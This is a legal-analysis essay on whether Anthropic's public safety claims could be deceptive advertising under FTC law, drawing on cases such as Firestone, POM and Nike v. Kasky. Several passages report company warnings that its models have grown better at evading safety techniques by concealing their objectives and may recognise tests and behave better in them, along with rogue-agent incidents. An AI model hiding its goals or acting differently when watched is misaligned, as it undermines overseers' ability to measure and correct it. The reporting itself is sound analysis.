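Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried "to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". This is a claim about effort, which is difficult to disprove. He also made a much more specific promise, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report any incidents. Anthropic would do this whether or not other companies followed.

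Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators had begun this work by the end of November. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that its track record validated its strategy, despite many mistakes. Internal records could confirm or undermine the claim about revenue, but whether the strategy has succeeded is a matter of opinion. Amodei still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believed AI could be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds like the old pause commitment, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on whether particular safeguards are in place.

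Amodei also described more concrete measures in the November essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. He called the waiting period experimental, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, added that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

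*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already suspended training of unreleased models for several weeks that year, after two incidents in the summer. All these claims concern events inside the company, so outsiders have to take its word for them. Only Anthropic knows, for example, when it had planned to start before the six-week delay, though FTC staff could ask for the original schedule.

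Anthropic's position on slowing down has changed somewhat. In June, according to Quartz (2026), it argued against an immediate pause by one company because this would only change who was in the lead. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators. The delays announced in November go a little further, but delaying one model for six weeks is consistent with opposing a long pause that rivals do not join.

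Direct comparisons with rivals are fairly rare in these texts. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that it "broadly" expects "to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks" once models can automate AI research, but that it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. In February, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, which is easy to check from the policies' dates. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, he wrote that it would be a mistake to see OpenAI's Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

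Anthropic's general strategy, however, does invite comparison with its competitors. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and its competitors copy them to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. This suggests that he sees safety as a reason to buy Claude, which may affect whether his essays count as advertising.

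### The warnings

Amodei's forecasts are much more alarming than the company's slogans. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic warned governments of "significant global security dangers". In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved far too slowly for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nolan reported that Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at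 10% to 25%.

These are opinions about the future that nobody could have proved true or false when he gave them, and they are mostly about AI in general, not Claude. The warnings in the S-1 relate more closely to Anthropic's own products. According to Nolan, the company told investors that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It uses Claude to write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage that work or introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

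In the warning most relevant to its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The *Risk Report* relies on such measurements when it describes the expected harm as low. The warning and the report can both be true, because the report describes the models of August and the warning is about a possible trend. But a customer who knew about the trend might have less confidence in the next favourable report.

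### Who hears which message

A company can consistently call a technology dangerous and itself careful. A chainsaw maker can warn that chainsaws cause terrible injuries and advertise the best blade guard, and the warning makes the guard more attractive. Amodei similarly writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. If Amodei is right, the danger is a reason to want careful developers. The chainsaw analogy is limited, though, because anyone can test a blade guard, while Anthropic admits that its own tests often leave it uncertain.

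Anthropic's reasons for speaking also differ by audience. A company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, and full warnings make it harder for them to sue if one of those risks comes true. Warnings take up about 30% of Anthropic's S-1, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026). Anthropic cautions in the filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti complained that the filing describes harms mainly by how they would affect shareholders, not everyone else. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly, so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

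Lawmakers mostly hear the forecasts, which support Amodei's case for regulation. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei's argument that voluntary action by companies will not be enough without laws that bind everyone. Researchers get system cards and Risk Reports, which contain many qualifications. A person who downloads Claude to help with a letter will probably see the short description of the company and perhaps a news story, but is unlikely to read a system card or a 240,000-word filing.

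All of this material is public, and newspapers reported the warnings in the S-1 on the day it appeared, so Anthropic has not hidden them from consumers. But the most reassuring statements are the shortest and easiest to find, while most of the qualifications are in documents few customers open. The table below gives examples of each kind of statement and shows whether a regulator with access to the company's records could check them.

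| Statement | Source, date and main audience | Kind | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and products that "put safety at the frontier" | Anthropic website, October 2026; the public | Mission | No |
| Expected harm from known misalignment "is low" | Anthropic, August 2026; researchers | Factual claim | Partly: the test results, but not the overall judgement |
| Internal jailbreak-finding matches or beats the bug bounty | Anthropic, October 2026; researchers | Factual claim | Yes |
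| A new Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic, July 2026; governments and researchers | Promise | Yes |
| A 14-day wait before using new frontier models in capabilities research | Lotz on Amodei's essay, November 2026; lawmakers | Promise | Yes |
| "We would stop" if safe AI came to seem impossible | Amodei, November 2026; lawmakers | Promise | No: it depends on what the company's leaders believe |
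| Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk | Anthropic, July 2026; governments and researchers | Comparison | No: it has no agreed measure |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Amodei, September 2026; lawmakers | Forecast | No |

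## How the deception test applies to a safety claim

A safety claim can violate Section 5 even if the company sincerely believes it, and inaccuracy alone does not make a claim illegal. The FTC (1983) explained the test in its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a House committee chairman that drew together decades of cases. The test has three elements. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The letter is a policy, not a statute, and two commissioners dissented from it, but courts apply much the same test. Fair (2019) notes that a federal appeals court cited the letter with approval in 1992.

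The FTC can prove deception without showing that a company intended to deceive consumers or actually misled any of them. A customer who relies on a false claim is no better off if the company made it by mistake. Evidence of intent still helps the FTC. If a company meant to convey a particular message, the FTC presumes that consumers could reasonably read the claim that way. If the company knew the claim was false, the FTC presumes that it mattered to consumers.

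### What a claim conveys

A claim is express if the company states it outright, as in "outside experts test every model before release". It is implied if consumers have to infer it. An old Listerine label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that together they conveyed a false message that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. An AI company might similarly advertise a "safety-tested" chatbot with a photograph of a child doing homework. Many parents would assume that the company had tested the chatbot for use by children, even though it never wrote that.

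FTC staff can often identify an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. If the meaning is less obvious, they need evidence such as a consumer survey or expert testimony, and they can lose the case without it. The commissioners once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because staff had not shown that buyers thought Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression. It looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it took from a court, so an advertisement can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. The law therefore covers half-truths. In the D.C. Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1977), the carmaker had advertised the results of a magazine's fuel tests on its Plymouth Valiant and Dodge Dart. In the same tests, the V8 versions used more fuel than comparable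 Chevrolet Novas, and Chrysler had sold about a quarter of its Valiants and a third of its Darts with V8 engines. The court upheld the FTC's finding of deception.

A company has no general duty to publish everything consumers might like to know, but it must disclose whatever is necessary to keep its own statements from misleading them. A developer probably doesn't deceive anyone merely by leaving foreign languages out of its advertising. But if it advertises that its model refused almost every dangerous request in testing, and omits that the model did much worse in languages other than English, it has a problem like Chrysler's.

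Disclaimers can fix a misleading claim, but they often don't. The FTC assumes that many people read only the headline, and a customer who learns the truth later, on the label or at the till, may already have been deceived. The disclaimer's content matters too. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, Judge Srinivasan (2015) upheld most of the FTC's case against a pomegranate juice seller that had called its medical studies "promising" and "preliminary" while describing the results in glowing terms. The FTC had decided that such adjectives put a positive spin on the studies and did little to warn anyone. It added that a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed the outcome.

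Most of Anthropic's qualifications are fairly plain. When it called some of its assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 "more subjective than we would like", it gave readers a reason to doubt them. Its remark in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it "cannot make guarantees" is more of a stock phrase. The FTC gave little weight to a similar one from Listerine's maker, which admitted that the mouthwash would not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them. The FTC also asks whether consumers could have found missing information elsewhere, so a public system card helps Anthropic somewhat, though not much when customers never open it.

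### Reasonable consumers and puffery

A company is liable for a misunderstanding only if the consumer's reading of the claim is reasonable. In a 1963 case that the FTC quoted in its policy statement, the commissioners observed that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that an American baker doesn't deceive them by selling it. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority of consumers.

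That minority can be quite small. In 1967 and 1968, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and described the tough tests and inspections behind it. The FTC found the advertisement deceptive, and Judge Edwards upheld the finding in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973). Both sides agreed that Firestone had done its best to use the industry's finest manufacturing and testing methods, and that even these could not ensure that every tyre was free of defects. In Firestone's own survey, most people thought it was promising less than absolute safety, but 15.3% of the tyre buyers thought that every tyre was free of defects, or safe however they used it. Edwards suggested that misleading 10% would have been enough.

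The Firestone case is awkward for any AI developer that calls its product safe. Like Firestone, Anthropic admits that its tests cannot catch everything, so if it advertised Claude as "the safe AI", having done its best would be no more of a defence than it was for Firestone. Anthropic's position is better because it publishes its doubts, whereas Firestone's advertisement did not suggest any limit to the tyre's safety. Firestone was also appealing against a decision by the FTC, and an appeals court must accept the agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. If the FTC sued Anthropic in a federal district court, the judge would decide what the claim meant without deferring to the agency.

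The FTC generally leaves puffery alone because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously or expect a company to have evidence for it. "The most thoughtful AI in the world" is probably puffery. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends heavily on its context. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC found that the phrase, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, made people more likely to believe the antenna was better than its rivals. Edwards likewise accepted that "The Safe Tire" contained some puffing, but Firestone still lost. A vague word such as "responsible" may therefore be harmless in a slogan but make a list of specific safeguards more convincing.

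The FTC treats opinions similarly. A company can give an opinion it honestly holds, as long as it doesn't misstate the basis and consumers understand where the opinion comes from and how far to trust it. Because people rely on experts, the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. In its Risk Report, Anthropic judges that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Calling this a judgement doesn't by itself exempt it from the deception test. Readers could reasonably assume that Anthropic's researchers had looked hard for such problems. But the report also explains the reasoning and lists ways it could be wrong, so anyone who reads the judgement in context has a fair idea of its limits.

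The FTC is also wary of bringing cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a dishonest seller of such products soon loses customers. Many people use Claude every day for little or no money, and they would quickly notice if it wrote bad letters. But they can't tell from ordinary use whether Claude would help someone plan an attack, or how well Anthropic protects it from theft.

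### Why the FTC presumes that safety matters to buyers

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies don't usually pay to advertise things customers don't care about. It presumes the same of claims, express or implied, that significantly involve health or safety. In its Firestone decision, it called tyre safety "an issue of great significance to consumers" and wrote that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" on the subject. A company can try to rebut the presumption. Anthropic, for example, might produce a survey in which customers said they chose Claude for its price and coding ability and never thought about safety.

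The FTC does not judge whether customers' preferences are justified, so if people prefer a cautious developer, it would not help Anthropic to argue that caution doesn't make the chatbot any better. A claim can also be material because it affects what customers do after they buy. In 1982, for example, the FTC issued a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. Similarly, a business that believes its AI agent is constantly monitored might let it work overnight without supervising it.

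It is harder to decide what "safety" covers. With a tyre, it means that the driver doesn't crash. In AI, it can mean that a chatbot doesn't give its user dangerous advice, that criminals can't steal the model, or that a future system won't escape human control. The presumption clearly fits the first meaning. It fits broader meanings less clearly, because Anthropic's precautions against biological weapons, for example, protect someone who pays for Claude to help with spreadsheets no more than a neighbour who has never used it.

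FTC lawyers could reply that some customers do care about such things. According to a legal treatise quoted in the 1983 statement, ordinary people attach importance to "many more-or-less sentimental considerations". Amodei has also written that responsible practices sometimes win customers. Still, a cautious lawyer would not rely on the presumption alone for a claim about catastrophic risk. Better evidence would be a survey, or sales records in which customers gave Anthropic's policies as a reason for choosing Claude over a rival.

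### The evidence a company needs before it speaks

Even a true claim can be illegal if the company had no good evidence for it when it made the claim. The FTC established this rule in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn remedy. Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalled that the FTC weighed costs and benefits on a sliding scale to decide how much evidence an advertiser needs. The FTC initially treated a violation of the rule as an unfair practice, but soon treated it as a deceptive one as well. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) traces that change to a 1974 decision. It also quotes a 1977 decision in which the FTC reasoned that anyone who makes a product claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

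The FTC confirmed the rule in a 1984 policy statement on substantiation. If an advertisement gives no indication of how much evidence there is, the company needs a reasonable basis, and the FTC decides what is reasonable from what lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim and the type of product;
- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true;
- the cost of obtaining the evidence;
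- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

A company needs more support for a claim if it mentions its evidence. When an advertiser writes "tests show" or "studies prove", it must have at least the support it describes. If it names a particular kind of test, it must have done that test. If it only suggests scientific proof in general terms, it needs enough evidence to satisfy experts in the field. As Srinivasan explained, an advertiser can mention a study without implying such proof if it describes the research in enough detail for consumers to judge it for themselves. POM, however, presented its studies as convincing proof by using medical symbols and boasting about the millions it had spent on research.

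A good test can also be too narrow for the claim it is meant to support. Firestone advertised that another of its tyres would "stop 25% quicker". In ten runs on wet, smooth concrete at 15 miles an hour, the tyre's average stopping distance was 29.8% shorter than that of a narrower Firestone tyre. Nobody disputed the results, and Edwards was "by no means sure" that the claim was false. Firestone lost because one surface could not represent roads across the country. The FTC's expert witness had used five surfaces and around 65 sets of tyres to develop his own test method.

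AI developers face a similar difficulty on a much larger scale. A model can receive any request in any wording, and a test covers only a tiny sample. The Risk Report also acknowledges that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they behave better in the tests they recognise, good results are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

The Pfizer factors conflict on what would be a reasonable basis for calling a model "safe". A false claim could lead to serious harm, and customers can't check it, so the FTC would expect substantial evidence. FindLaw's legal guide *Frequently Asked Questions* tells small businesses that most safety claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". But truthful safety information is useful to buyers, and complete testing is impossible, so requiring it would stop companies from telling customers anything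 about safety. Expert opinion settled the matter for POM, where medical researchers testified that only randomised trials could show that juice treats or prevents disease. It may not do so here, because AI has no equally settled standard and each side could probably find respectable experts to support it.

The evidence Anthropic needs depends on how much it claims. If it called Claude "safe" without qualification, some customers would take this to cover every use, and no existing test could support that. It might support a narrower claim, such as "safe for everyday office work", with tests on typical tasks, attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave, and records of problems with earlier models in real use, provided that staff had looked into the bad results as well as the good ones. A claim that a named model refused 98% of requests in a published test needs little support beyond the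 test itself, as long as the company doesn't suggest that the figure holds everywhere.

The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, and it often sees little point in pursuing a claim that turns out to be true. But the company can't use new research to fill a gap in the research it had when it made the claim. These limits apply only when the FTC charges that a claim lacked substantiation. If it charges that a claim was false, it can use evidence from any date. A security failure in July could therefore help prove that a claim made in March was false, but it would not by itself prove that the company lacked a reasonable basis for the claim in March.

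A claim that stays online also needs evidence that still holds. POM advertised that its juice reduced arterial plaque by 30%, based on a study in which ten patients drank it. Larger studies of 73 and 289 people then found no significant benefit, but POM ran about seventy more advertisements in 2008 and 2009 without mentioning those studies. A developer would be in much the same position if it left a reassuring web page unchanged after its own engineers found a serious weakness.

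### When the customer is a business

Many of Claude's buyers are companies with their own engineers, lawyers and security staff. Congress banned deceptive practices in commerce without defining "consumer", and the FTC reads the ban as protecting business customers too. Cole (2008) gave the first court ruling on the question in *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp*. The customers were small businesses, religious bodies and other nonprofits that had leased a supposedly revolutionary telephone device on the promise of large savings. They had signed leases stating that the equipment was not for personal, family or household purposes, but the judge held that they were still consumers. He relied partly on a rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own statute, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. He also found support in the act's text and history, so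 a court could reach the same result without that rule.

Few companies have fought the point since. The lawyers Bieker and Leach (2022), in *The FTC Thinks B2B ‘Customers’ Are ‘Consumers’*, knew of only a handful of district court challenges, all of which seemed to favour the FTC. They say the agency's position covers small and medium-sized businesses, whose managers it treats much like ordinary consumers. A case whose only victims were a global bank's AI specialists would be less familiar.

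In January 2026, the FTC won an appeal against Corpay, which sells fuel cards that employers give to their drivers. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) noted that Corpay had over 200,000 business customers, the largest of which included "highly sophisticated companies" such as FedEx and Coca-Cola. According to a summary by the legal database Casemine, Corpay's arguments about sophisticated customers and small print largely failed because most of its customers were small businesses and its disclaimers were hard to read or contradicted the main promise. The law firm Carlton Fields' *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear Conspicuous Disclosure* concludes that even a prominent disclosure should not contradict the claim it qualifies.

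The National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms FTC Injunction Requiring Express Informed Consent for Fees* (2026) reports that the FTC challenged what Corpay had told customers about limiting purchases to "fuel only", as well as its claims about price. The "fuel only" claim described a safeguard, since an employer wants such a card so that drivers can't use it for anything else. A claim that an AI agent can open only the files its owner has approved would appeal to a business for the same reason.

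Business customers are therefore unlikely to fall outside Section 5 altogether, but their expertise affects how the FTC would read a claim. If a company directs a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, it judges drug advertisements for doctors by what doctors know. A security engineer knows that no safeguard stops every attack, so "robust protection against jailbreaks" would not lead her to expect perfection, which favours Anthropic. It also helps Anthropic that she is more likely to read the system card and that her company may run its own tests before it signs a contract.

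Technical language can favour the FTC. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) observes that words such as "sandboxed", "isolated" and "monitored" can be harmless description in one context and a testable product claim in another, such as a sales presentation to a large company. A casual user may barely notice "sandboxed", but to an engineer it means that the agent runs in a closed environment with no route to other systems, and she may connect the agent to valuable data because she believes this. Expertise also doesn't help with facts that only the seller has. The bank's specialists can test Claude by attacking it, but this won't show them whether Anthropic follows its own procedures.

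Anthropic also makes many of its claims to everyone at once. Experts' understanding of a public web page would not protect the company if a significant minority of ordinary subscribers reasonably understood it differently. FTC lawyers would therefore want to know who saw each claim, and the sales presentations in Anthropic's files could matter more than its website.

### A slogan, a safeguard and a promise

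The slogan in Anthropic's website footer about putting safety at the frontier is a representation, but most people would take from it only that the company cares about safety. FTC lawyers would have to show that consumers read a factual claim into it, such as a comparison with other chatbots, and then overcome the puffery defence. That defence is strong here because the footer includes no test or measure of safety, whereas Firestone called a product safe and described the tests that supposedly proved it. If the lawyers got that far, materiality would be easier to show, because a claim that one chatbot is safer than another fits the presumption of materiality well.

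The slogan alone is a poor basis for a deception case. A consumer survey could change that if, say, a fifth of respondents understood the slogan as a comparison and Anthropic had no comparative tests. A sales page could also change that if it put the slogan above a list of specific protections, some of which did not exist. Records showing that managers regularly overruled safety staff to meet launch dates would prove deception only if consumers took the slogan as a statement about how the company makes such decisions.

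Anthropic's October 2026 claim that its own method for finding jailbreaks had matched or beaten its bug bounty programme is different because it is an express claim about a comparison the company had carried out. Anthropic must therefore have the comparison, and the result must be what it reported. FTC staff would ask whether both sides attacked the same models with the same amount of time, who decided which jailbreaks were serious, and whether the outsiders found any important ones that the automated system missed. They would also look at what the test covered, as in the tyre case, because a method that does well on chemistry questions may do badly on cybersecurity.

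The readers of this claim are mainly researchers and security professionals, who would expect a careful measurement but would not conclude that Claude is immune to jailbreaks, as a less expert reader might. Anthropic would be in more trouble if it used the result in marketing to suggest that customers were now protected, because finding a weakness does not fix it. The FTC would presume that the claim was material because it is express and concerns safety. Anthropic could answer that hardly any customers read its roadmap updates and that its sales staff never mentioned the result. No public evidence suggests that the comparison was flawed. Of the three statements, this one would be the easiest to prove or disprove from internal records.

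A promise needs a slightly different analysis because it cannot be true or false when made in the same way as a statement of fact. By making a promise, a company implies that it intends to keep it and has some reason to think it can. If both are true, a later change of mind does not make the original promise deceptive. The FTC does treat some broken promises as deceptive, such as a seller's guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery that it often failed to meet. The sellers in the FTC's examples had made promises to customers about the goods or services they were buying, and broke them while the promises were still in force.

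Anthropic's old commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind fits that pattern only loosely, because customers were not its main audience and the company had reserved the right to revise it. A reasonable official would know that companies change their policies, but a reasonable customer who had only read a news story about the pledge might well have thought it was permanent. A reservation in a long policy document would not necessarily correct that impression. Materiality would be the weakest element, because the commitment was about training future models and preventing catastrophes, and the FTC would need evidence that it affected people's decisions to buy or use Claude.

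Intent is not an element of deception, but what Anthropic's leaders believed when they made the promise could still decide such a case, because the promise was a statement about their intentions. If they had never expected to pause, or already thought some of the higher safeguards were impossible, the policy would have been misleading from the start. The dates in early 2026 also matter. If the company had firmly decided to drop the commitment and its sales staff kept citing it to customers until the announcement, those statements would have been misleading even if the promise was sincere in 2023. If the company had trained a model in breach of the old policy while telling customers that it was complying, the FTC could treat that claim as an ordinary false statement of fact.

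## When a chief executive's statements count as advertising

Amodei made some of Anthropic's most specific safety claims in policy essays that do not look like advertisements. Whether the FTC could act against a false statement in an essay depends mainly on whether a court would call it commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so the FTC can ban it even if the company made an honest mistake. Political argument and opinion have much stronger protection. If a court treated an essay as political, the FTC would probably have to prove fraud, meaning that Amodei knew a factual statement was false and intended to mislead. The Supreme Court described those conditions in 2003, when it let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied to donors about how much of their money would reach veterans.

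The FTC can use a statement as evidence even if it isn't commercial. Suppose Amodei wrote in an essay that a type of test was unreliable while Anthropic's sales staff presented it as proof of safety. FTC lawyers could quote the essay to show what the company knew, but the violation would be the sales claim.

### How courts recognise commercial speech

The Supreme Court ruled in 1942 that the Constitution did not protect advertising, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Central Hudson Test*. It changed course in 1976, in a case about a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices, but still allowed governments to act against false or misleading advertisements. The justices thought the truth of an advertisement was easier to establish than that of a political statement, the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. That reasoning fits Amodei's statements about Anthropic's own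 test results, which the company can check, better than his statements about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which nobody can look up.

The modern test comes from a 1980 decision about electricity. New York's utility regulator had banned advertising that promoted the use of electricity during a fuel shortage in 1973, and the ban was still in force three years after the shortage had passed, according to Teaching American History's *Central Hudson Gas and Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission*. The power company sued and won 8–1. Under the *Central Hudson* test, a court works through four points:

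1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government can ban it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

New York failed on the fourth point because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient uses of electricity. In a deception case, the first point matters most. The other three become relevant when the FTC drafts an order, because an order can also restrict truthful statements.

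The test applies only to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale. For less obvious cases, courts usually look to the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products*. Youngs, a condom maker, wanted to mail unsolicited flyers and pamphlets, which a federal law prohibited. Some of the pamphlets discussed venereal disease and family planning. Justice Marshall considered the combination of their advertising content, their reference to a specific product and the sender's economic motive strong evidence that they were commercial, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp*. None of these features was enough alone, and the Court did not require all three. It agreed with the trial court that the mailings were commercial and that the ban went too far.

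In *Bolger*, the Court warned that a company cannot gain full protection for an advertisement by linking its product to a public debate. It also treated one pamphlet as commercial speech even though the pamphlet discussed condoms almost entirely in general terms and identified Youngs only at the end. An essay by Amodei about "AI" could therefore promote Claude without naming it. But the Court had in mind companies with a large enough share of the market to benefit from promoting the product in general, which may not describe Anthropic, since it has strong competitors.

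Economic motive is also hard to judge, because a chief executive nearly always has one. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2021 that the speaker must have acted primarily from that motive. Amodei would say that he writes about AI risk to prevent disasters, and he could point out that some of his writing might frighten customers away.

### The unfinished argument over Nike

The closest case to a technology company defending its safety record is a lawsuit over Nike's defense of its labor practices. In 1996 and 1997, news outlets reported unsafe conditions at factories in Southeast Asia that made Nike's products. Nike responded with press releases, editorial advertisements, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors, denying that it mistreated workers or failed to pay them proper overtime. The consumer activist Marc Kasky sued Nike and five of its officers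 in 1998 under California's consumer laws, according to *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE.

Two California courts dismissed the suit because they considered Nike's campaign part of a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3. In a passage that a Federalist Society article quotes, the majority looked at "the speaker, the intended audience, and the content of the message". It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was a commercial speaker, was addressing people who might buy its shoes, and was making factual statements about its own operations to promote sales.

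The US Supreme Court heard arguments in April 2003 but dismissed the case without ruling on it, and the two sides later settled. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nike v. Kasky*, Justice Stevens thought the case raised new questions because Nike had blended commercial speech with debate on public issues, but he saw no need to answer them yet. Justices Breyer and O'Connor wanted to decide the case and thought Nike would probably win. Breyer objected partly because California let Kasky sue even though Nike's statements had not injured him. That objection would not apply to the FTC, a government agency with a duty to protect consumers.

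Lawyers still disagree about who was right. Thomas Goldstein, one of Nike's lawyers, complained that California had made "essentially any public discussion by businesses of their operations" commercial speech. A company in that position might not answer its critics, because an honest error could make it liable, while the critics could make a similar error at little risk. *If the Shoe Fits*, a law review note about the letters to universities, defends the California decision. The letters are the easiest part of the campaign to see as salesmanship, since athletic directors buy a lot of sports equipment. Nike could also find out what happened in the factories that made its shoes much more easily than its customers could. *Kasky v. Nike and Commercial Speech* (2004) puts much of the blame on the Supreme Court, whose definitions do not properly cover speech that is partly commercial and partly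 political.

The California ruling still matters to Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, because a plaintiff could rely on it in a California state court. A federal judge hearing an FTC case would not have to follow it and would start from *Bolger*, which is compatible with either side's view of Nike.

### How the FTC treats statements outside paid advertisements

Section 5 covers acts and practices in commerce, whether or not anyone paid to publish them. The FTC has brought cases over privacy policies, product packaging, sales calls and replies to journalists. In November 2014, after news reports that Uber employees had looked at passengers' travel records, the company announced a strict policy against it and promised to monitor employees' access. In a 2017 complaint, the FTC alleged that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system within a year. Uber's statement responded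 to bad publicity, much like Nike's, but it also assured customers that a specific safeguard was in place. Uber settled, so no court decided whether the First Amendment protected the statement.

In the 1980s the FTC challenged "Of Cigarettes and Science", an article in the style of an opinion column that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had paid newspapers to print. The article suggested that a large medical study had cast doubt on the link between smoking and heart disease. An FTC judge dismissed the complaint because he considered the article political speech. In 1988 the commissioners reinstated the complaint, reasoning that a company selling cigarettes had paid to make factual claims about their effect on health. Reynolds settled before a trial. In 1977 a federal appeals court had already upheld an FTC order against an egg industry group for advertising that no scientific evidence linked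 eggs to heart disease. The group could take part in the scientific debate but could not misrepresent the evidence about a product it was promoting.

All these companies were describing something customers used or bought. The FTC has much less precedent for cases in which an executive discusses the future of an industry.

### A product launch and an essay

Suppose Amodei introduces a new Claude model on stage and says that it resisted more attacks in testing than any rival. His statement would have all the features in *Bolger*, since he would be at a promotional event, naming a product and obviously hoping to sell it. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that launch talks often mix product news with predictions and policy, and that a few remarks in reply to a journalist are not a prepared advertisement. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1989, when the organisers of Tupperware parties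 in student dormitories said that they also taught home economics. The Court reasoned that nothing required them to combine the lessons with the sales talk, so the sales talk was still commercial speech. A court would very probably treat the claim about testing the same way, even if Amodei also discussed the future of humanity.

An essay, such as the November one in which Amodei reported the six-week training delay, is much harder to classify. FTC lawyers would use the California court's reasoning to argue that it was advertising, because the head of a company was describing its operations to readers who include customers. Amodei has also written that responsible practices sometimes win customers. The lawyers could add that companies often advertise their image without mentioning a product. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a supermarket's magazine page congratulating Michael Jordan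 on entering the Hall of Fame was commercial speech, because the page promoted the supermarket's brand.

Anthropic would reply that the essay sells nothing and makes a case for what governments and companies should do. The report of a delay is part of that case because it shows that a developer can slow down and what it loses by doing so. In 1988 the Supreme Court gave full protection to charity appeals because the request for money was "inextricably intertwined" with the charity's message, and Anthropic could say the same of facts that support a policy proposal. This is probably the better argument for readers who find the essay online themselves. It would be weaker if Anthropic's sales staff sent the essay to a bank that was choosing an AI supplier, or if marketing staff had added the paragraph about the delay. The FTC's request for marketing materials could show whether either happened.

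### Testimony to lawmakers

Testimony has the strongest legal protection of the four settings. When Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee in 2023 about biological attacks, he was using his right to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to railroads that had run a partly deceptive publicity campaign for laws against their competitors in trucking. Later courts have extended this protection to other laws. Lying to Congress can be a crime, but prosecutors would handle it, not the FTC.

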